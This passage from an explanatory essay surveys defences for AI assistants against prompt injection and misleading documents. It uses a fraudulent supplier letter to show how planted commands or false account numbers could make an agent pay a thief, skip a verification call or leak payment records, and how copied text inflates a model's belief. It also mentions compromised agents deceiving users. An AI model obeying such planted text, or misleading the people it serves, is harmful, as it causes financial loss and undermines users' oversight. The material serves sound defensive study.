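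OpenAI says the check doesn't guarantee, among other things, that a page's content is trustworthy or that a site won't try to manipulate the user. The check also wouldn't prevent the loss in version 3 of the letter, which happens through a payment without any secret leaving the company.

### CaMeL and the supplier's letter

Payments need a finer control, because the clerk does want the assistant to pay the supplier. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, controls which information can reach which tool. Simon Willison (2025), the developer who coined the term prompt injection, judged in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the design ended a period of "alarmingly little progress" on the problem. In *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, Schneier (2025) also called it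 an important advance.

CaMeL uses two language models and doesn't fully trust either. TechSpot gives a plain account of the parts. If the clerk asks the assistant to pay the invoice in a letter, they work together like this:

1. A planner, which sees the clerk's request but not the letter, writes the steps as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. The program passes the letter to a second model, the reader, which extracts the amount and the account number. The reader has no tools.
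3. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and keeps a record of each value's provenance. A number from the letter carries a label for the letter, and so does anything computed from it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares these labels with the company's policy. It then makes the call, blocks it or asks the clerk.

In simplified form, the program might be:

```
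letter  = read_letter()
invoice = reader("find the amount and the account number", letter)
pay(invoice.account, invoice.amount)
```

Write $u$ for the clerk's request and $x$ for the letter. The design makes the steps a function of the request alone, while the values still depend on both:

$$\text{steps} = S(u), \qquad \text{values} = V(u, x).$$

CaMeL removes a document's influence only where the task can do without it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that outside text can't derail a task in such a system, because only tool calls that the planner chose beforehand can run. This holds as long as the model that reads the text has no control over the steps. The same paper warns that separating the planner from the reading model doesn't necessarily protect the values passed to those calls, so CaMeL also needs policies.

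Versions 1 and 2 of the letter become much less effective because the planner never reads the order and the reader can't pay anyone. However, the order might still make the reader return the thief's account number as if it were the supplier's, which would have the same effect as version 3.

Version 3 puts a false account number where an account number belongs. The program runs exactly as planned, and if no policy covers the number, the company pays the thief. What stops this is a rule about who may supply the number. Let $W(v)$ be the set of parties who could have influenced a value $v$. If the program computes $v$ from $a$ and $b$, then

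$$W(v) = W(a) \cup W(b).$$

The company might allow a payment only if nobody outside its accounts department could have influenced the account number. This rule would accept a number from the company's own supplier records but reject one from a letter, however the letter was worded. It would also reject an honest supplier's new number until someone confirmed it and updated the records. The rule doesn't check the amount, which has to come from the invoice, so an inflated amount would get through unless the company had another rule, such as requiring the amount to match its purchase order.

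The result for version 4 depends on how the planner writes the program. If the program requires a phone call for every change of account, the letter's false exemption can't remove that step, because it never reaches the planner. But if the program has the reader decide whether a call is necessary, the reader may apply the exemption and answer no.

Version 5 fails because a program for paying an invoice has no step that sends files. Even when a task does involve sending files, a policy can forbid the transfer. Let $R(v)$ be the set of people who may read a value. For a value computed from $a$ and $b$,

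$$R(v) = R(a) \cap R(b),$$

and the interpreter allows a transfer only if every recipient is in $R(v)$. If the payment records are for the company's accounts staff only, they can't go to the portal, even if the letter has completely convinced the reader. They can't go to a genuine new auditor either until the company changes the policy.

### What CaMeL costs

The clerk's original request, to deal with the post, is harder than paying one invoice. The planner can't write the steps without knowing what the letters require, and it isn't allowed to read them. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* describes this as a fundamental limitation of strict separation, which offers no solution when untrusted text specifies the required actions. A company would have to either make narrower requests or let a document influence the steps and lose part of the guarantee.

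According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), switching on policies further reduces CaMeL's usefulness, halving it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The paper's own agent always enforces its rules and does about as well on those tasks as CaMeL without policies. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. Some of CaMeL's lost usefulness may therefore come from its particular design and policies, though the comparison depends on how strict each system's rules are.

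In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison explains why a developer might accept such drawbacks. Vendors often advertise that their detection products catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security. But he points out that designs like CaMeL are for developers and don't help end users.

### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible system from Microsoft researchers that also labels data by who could have written it and who may read it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) classes both systems as versions of Willison's two-model design. FIDES differs mainly in planning one step at a time. It shows the planner trusted data and hides untrusted data behind variable names, which the planner can pass to a tool without seeing the contents. The planner can read a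 variable's contents if it has to, but its later decisions then count as untrusted, and the policy may block them.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and a standard attack that plants commands. They counted 152 cases in which an ordinary agent carried out the attacker's goal. FIDES did so in 21 cases without policies and in none with them. The researchers had labelled every field that an AgentDojo attack uses as untrusted, but a company has to choose its labels without knowing where attacks will come from.

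The table gives the share of ordinary tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES with policies completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four settings, compared with 42% for an ordinary agent with policies and 84% for one without them. FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with policies grew from 8 to 16 percentage points with o1, a stronger reasoning model. Both models are old, and newer ones would probably handle the variables better.

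However, a better model can't recover all of the lost tasks. In banking, 43.8% of tasks need different actions depending on what the data contains, compared with 5% in office work. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file makes the agent's later decisions untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment. Costa and colleagues describe this block as the intended result. "Deal with the post" is the same kind of task.

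No attack succeeded in the test, but that result doesn't extend to version 3. The policies in the test mostly restricted what could lead the agent to call a tool, and didn't require the values it supplied to be trustworthy. FIDES could therefore pass a false account number from the letter to the payment tool in a variable that the planner never opened. Costa and colleagues also describe a stricter policy that requires trusted values, which would block the number.

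FIDES can also restrict the reader's answer to yes or no, or to a short list of options. A choice among $k$ options carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one. This is far too little to hold a planted command, so a policy may let the planner act on the answer even though it comes from untrusted text. However, the answer can still be false, and one false "no" is enough for a thief who wants the assistant to skip the phone call.

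### Design patterns for narrower agents

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) argues that general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees, and recommends building agents for specific jobs. Its principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. It describes six patterns, from an agent that only selects from a fixed list of actions to one that writes a full program, as CaMeL does. One pattern suits an agent that finds the month's invoices among many files and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model instance reads each file and can report only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file could still be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it can't affect how the other files are classified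 or make the agent send anything else.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker could achieve the same result by replacing the file with a real invoice. They reason similarly about product reviews, where a planted command can do no more than a well-written favourable review. In both cases, the design reduces a command to roughly the power of an ordinary misleading document. This greatly limits attacks that rely on commands, but it does not protect against documents that mislead without them.

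### Misleading text that triggers no action

The design-patterns paper, which three of CaMeL's designers co-wrote, describes attacks that these systems don't prevent. In one example, a user asks an agent to email the day's schedule to a manager. With a fixed plan, text planted in the calendar can't change the recipient or add another step, but it can change the content of the email. The program pattern, which CaMeL uses, has the same weakness. When an agent screens job applicants, a CV can still trick the model that reads it into reporting many years of experience the candidate doesn't have.

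Costa and colleagues accept this limit too. They give the example of an email that makes the reader produce an empty summary, which FIDES then sends to the right person. When they checked AgentDojo's scoring by hand, they didn't count an attack as successful if it only altered text, without changing the agent's plan or leaking confidential information. That is reasonable for a system that protects actions and secrets, but their count of zero successful attacks doesn't measure how often the agent passed on a falsehood.

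A misleading summary can also lead to a harmful action later. Suppose the clerk asks only for a summary of the post, and the assistant reports that the supplier has changed its bank account. The policy has no payment to block at this point. If the clerk believes the summary and asks the assistant to pay the new account, the account number now comes from the user. Costa and colleagues treat users' messages as trusted, as most designs do, so the false number would be labelled trusted and could pass even the strict rule about who may supply it.

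## Checking a document's claims against other sources

To catch a false account number even when the clerk repeats it, the company needs evidence about the account from a source other than the letter or someone who has only read it. That evidence can also distinguish an honest letter from a thief's identical copy, which no filter can do from the text alone.

### A phone call, a signature or a second record

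In the earlier example, three of 100 identical letters came from thieves. Suppose the company phones the supplier about each one. With invented numbers, the supplier's staff confirm 99% of genuine changes, because occasionally the person who answers hasn't heard about the change, and they wrongly confirm one thief's change in 1,000. After a "yes", the odds that the letter is fraudulent are

$$\frac{3}{97} \times \frac{0.001}{0.99} \approx \frac{1}{32{,}000}.$$

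After a "no", the odds of fraud are about 3 to 1. The call is informative because the thief doesn't control who answers it.

Whether a phone call to the supplier can confirm the new bank details in a letter depends on where the phone number comes from. A thief can print a false number at the top of the letter, and an assistant told to phone the supplier might use it. The company's policy prevents this by requiring a number already on file. The company should also confirm changes to phone numbers, since a thief could send a false number a month before the new bank details.

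The agents that Zhan and colleagues tested had no equivalent of this call, so their high error rates apply to systems that don't check documents against an outside source.

A supplier could also sign its letters digitally. It keeps a secret key $s$ and gives its customers a matching public key $v$. For a message $m$, its software computes a signature

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}(s, m),$$

and a customer runs $\text{Verify}(v, m, \sigma)$. In practice, this check accepts only a signature that someone with the secret key made for exactly that message. If a thief changes one digit of the account number, the check fails.

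A valid signature proves that someone with the key signed the letter and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the letter is true. Thomas Germain could have signed his article about the hot-dog championship, and the signature would have correctly identified him as the source of a made-up story. The company must also get the supplier's public key from somewhere other than the letter, or a thief could send his own key along with the signature. Anyone who steals the supplier's secret key can sign letters that pass the check.

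Knowing who sent the letter is almost enough to decide whether to trust the bank details in it. A signature helps much less with the false rule in version 4, because even a genuine supplier has no authority to make that rule.

A second record can help when the sender doesn't control it. The company can compare the amount on an invoice with its own purchase order, or check whether the "audit portal" in version 5 appears on its own list of auditors. A supplier's profile on a shared website is weaker evidence, because a thief with the supplier's password could change the profile to match the letter.

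### What three reports are worth

An assistant researching a product or a news event usually has no phone number on file to call for confirmation, so it has to compare documents with one another. Agreement between them should count for more if they are independent.

Suppose a claim has a 5% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 19, and each report of it is three times likelier to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. Three independent reports multiply the odds by three each time:

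$$\frac{1}{19} \times 3^3 = \frac{27}{19}, \qquad \frac{27}{27 + 19} \approx 59\%.$$

Now suppose the second and third reports are copies of the first. Once the first exists, the copies are equally likely to appear whether the claim is true or false, so they don't change the odds:

$$\frac{1}{19} \times 3 \times 1 \times 1 = \frac{3}{19}, \qquad \frac{3}{3 + 19} \approx 14\%.$$

An agent that counts copies of the same text as separate sources would judge the claim more likely true than false, even though the evidence gives it only about a one in seven chance of being true. An attacker could cause this mistake by posting the same text on three websites.

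Many real sources fall between these extremes, for instance when two reporters talk to different witnesses but rely on the same press release. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, quote a formula for one such case. If the sources' errors follow a normal distribution with the same variance and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two, then $k$ sources are worth

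$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.5$, three sources are worth 1.5, and no number of them is ever worth more than two.

### How models count copies

Copies are common in ordinary news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined 200,000 English news articles and found near-copies of 18.9% of them at other outlets. The true share is probably higher, since many copies would have been outside the sample.

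The team also gave each of four models 80 false claims about invented people, attributed to invented news outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. The table shows the share of claims that each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source | Three differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
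| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The increase from one report to three copies was statistically significant only for Llama 3.2 and phi4, and the note made no significant difference to either. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim, including the true ones, even though it accepted most claims from a single report. It seems to have treated the note as a warning instead of counting three copies as one report. All four models are old, but the task resembles judging a supplier's new account number, because the models had no knowledge of their own to compare with the reports.

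Shao and colleagues tested newer models on a more mathematical task. Each model had to estimate a probability from six reports, three from each of two sources, and the prompt stated how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other. The results imply that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities without help when reports from the same source erred independently. In that case, telling them to count each source only once raised their typical error to about 21 percentage points, because they followed the instruction and ignored useful evidence. The same instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copies.

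Some recent models can correctly weigh reports that depend on one another when they know how dependent the reports are. A web search rarely provides that information, so an agent has to find out which pages copied which.

Metales and colleagues built software that groups apparent copies of a report and shows the model only the earliest report in each group. Comparing the wording catches most lightly edited reprints but none of the copies that a language model has rewritten. To catch those, the software treats a later report as a copy if fewer than 40% of its names, dates, figures and quotations are missing from the earlier one.

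In a test on real articles with inserted claims, the share of copied lies that phi4 accepted fell from 57% to 9%. For rewritten copies, it fell from 67% to 14%, or to 34% if the rewriter had added invented details. The share of true claims the model accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points. The 9% figure is somewhat too favorable because the team had used the same kind of text comparison to find those groups of copies.

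The software was much worse at spotting articles in which journalists had reworked a shared source, catching only 17% of them. It also gave almost no protection when two outlets agreed on a lie and wrote separate articles about it. The model phi4 accepted 61% of these lies with the software and 62% without it.

### Answering from each source separately

Another approach is to limit how much any one passage can affect the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which has the model answer the question from each retrieved passage separately, so a false passage can corrupt only one of the answers.

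For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a majority vote of the model's separate answers. For open questions, one version collects keywords from the separate answers, counts each at most once per answer, discards the rare ones and asks the model to answer again using the rest. Another version adds up the probabilities of each possible next token across the separate runs.

The vote comes with a guarantee. Suppose an attacker controls $f$ of the passages, and let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the votes for the first and second most popular answers among the others. The attacker can add at most $f$ votes to the runner-up, so the leading answer is safe if

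$$n_1 - n_2 > f.$$

If two of ten passages are false, the other eight might produce six votes for the right answer, one for a wrong answer and one "I don't know". The right answer leads by five votes, so the two false passages can't change the result. If five of the ten are false, the right answer can lead by at most five votes among the other five, which the false passages could match, so the guarantee always fails.

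Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on small models that are now old, with one false passage in ten. Whatever the attacker wrote, it guaranteed Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B a correct answer on 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of questions with short open answers. Actual attacks did much less damage than the guarantee allows for, and none succeeded more than 15% of the time, compared with up to 100% without the defence. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary retrieval.

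Xiang and colleagues don't try to defend against cases where false passages outnumber the accurate ones that help answer the question. If the search finds Germain's article and nine pages that don't mention hot-dog eating, his article supplies the only answer. RobustRAG also counts passages instead of sources, so five copies of one false claim count five times. And because the model processes each passage separately, RobustRAG doesn't suit questions that require combining facts from several documents, such as an invoice and a purchase order.

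### Giving some sources more weight

A search system can also favour sources that tend to be reliable. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies a document's relevance to the question by a fixed score for its type of source, such as 0.90 for a government page and 0.50 for a blog. A blog post with a relevance of 0.8 scores 0.40 and ranks below a government page with a relevance of 0.5, which scores 0.45. The source-type scores are assumptions about health information rather than estimates from data.

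*A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system that scores sources' reliability using users' feedback on whether answers were correct. This works only if users eventually discover the errors, and a source could supply accurate information to earn a good score before supplying false information.

*ConflictRAG* (2026) first classifies disagreements between documents. If they contradict each other on a fact, it ranks them by authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the other documents. According to the paper, the consistency criterion may favour a wrong majority and adds only 2.1% to accuracy. If the documents describe different periods, the system prefers the latest. That is sensible for most changes over time, but it would favour a thief's letter giving a new account number for a supplier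 over the old number on file.

Models already favour some sources over others. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how 13 open models choose between conflicting tables of facts about fictional people, places and organisations. Most models preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. But when a social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models chose it over the government's. The models responded more to repeated text than to the number of sources. Repeating the table shifted their preferences by 30 points on average, compared with about 6 for naming a second user above a single table.

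Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped but usually wasn't enough. Schuster and colleagues then trained Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. This training, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and preserved at least 72.5% of the model's original preference between sources. The models had to choose an answer without writing out their reasoning, so the results may differ in ordinary use.

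All of these methods depend on knowing where a document really came from. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that naming a source changes how much weight models give to evidence, even if the name is unverified. A system that gives government pages extra weight should identify them by web address or signature, because anyone can type a ministry's name at the top of a page.

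### The person who approves the payment

When the sources conflict, or there is only one, the assistant can stop and ask its user. Developers often rely on this for consequential actions, but the person approving them may know less than the assistant. Suppose a letter falsely claims that a supplier has changed bank accounts, and the assistant asks a clerk to approve a payment "to the supplier's new account". A clerk who hasn't seen the letter has no reason to doubt that the account belongs to the supplier.

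*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measures how the information in a prompt affects approvals. In one scenario, a user wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A supplier's note tricks the agent into copying the raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the approver can spot the problem only if they know how the agent made the file.

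Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
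| The same information, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People whose prompts gave them more information clearly approved fewer unsafe requests. The difference between the last two prompts is less certain and could be due to chance, because only 20 people used each one. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They might do worse at work, where unsafe requests are rare and approvers have less reason to stay alert. The volunteers were unpaid and recruited through social media, so professional reviewers may behave differently.

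Both of the fuller prompts used a record of the agent's actions instead of the agent's description of them. This would help with version 5 of the supplier's letter, where the log of actions would show payment records going to an outside portal. It would help less with version 3, because even an accurate log would show only that the letter gave an account number and that the assistant used it. The prompt would have to add that the number appears only in that letter and differs from the one on file. A system like CaMeL already tracks where each value came from, so it could supply this warning.

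Hossain and colleagues didn't test a false statement of this kind, so their percentages don't show how often a clerk would approve a payment to a thief. They cite another 2026 study as finding that people rarely notice when a compromised agent is deceiving them.

Frequent approval requests also encourage people to approve without looking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents causing problems with users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. The reports only cover cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often approval works.

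Users would see fewer prompts if they approved a whole plan at once. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes this option, along with rules that let users choose which actions need approval. Approving a plan wouldn't catch the false account number, because the clerk does want to "pay the supplier's invoice". A rule that requires approval only when an account number differs from the one on file would produce few prompts, and each would give the clerk a specific reason to phone.

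### The cost of checking, and claims that only one party can know

If each call about new bank details takes ten minutes, checking 100 letters takes almost 17 hours and catches about three thieves. The calls are worthwhile for large payments, but no company has time to confirm every statement in its post this way. Approving requests also takes time. At the median speeds in the study, 100 requests a day would take about 55 minutes with the consequence prompt and 27 with the short description.

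Checking sometimes saves time, though. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work at intermediate steps reduced the time to complete a task by 13.54%. A user who catches a mistake early doesn't have to redo everything that follows from it. This benefit applies to ordinary errors, which are much more common than fraud.

The essay on Schneier on Security suggests that an agent can be only two of fast, smart and secure. It recommends a fast and secure agent for a drive-through restaurant, trained narrowly to take food orders and refer everything else to a manager. An invoice assistant could similarly pay accounts already on file by itself and pass every change to a clerk, though this would delay some honest suppliers.

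Requiring a second source also blocks true claims that have only one. In a simulation by Metales and colleagues, half of the true claims came from a single source, and a rule that required two independent sources rejected all of these. In their test on real articles, the same kind of rule accepted 99% of the lies told by two colluding sources.

Some claims have no second source. Only the researchers may know whether they ran an experiment, and only the people at a private meeting know what they agreed. Phoning a supplier can confirm that it sent a letter, which is enough to verify its bank details but not everything else in the letter. If the supplier bills for 40 hours of repair work that took 30, the phone call and a valid signature will confirm only that the supplier sent the bill. The customer can't dispute the hours unless someone on its side kept track of them.
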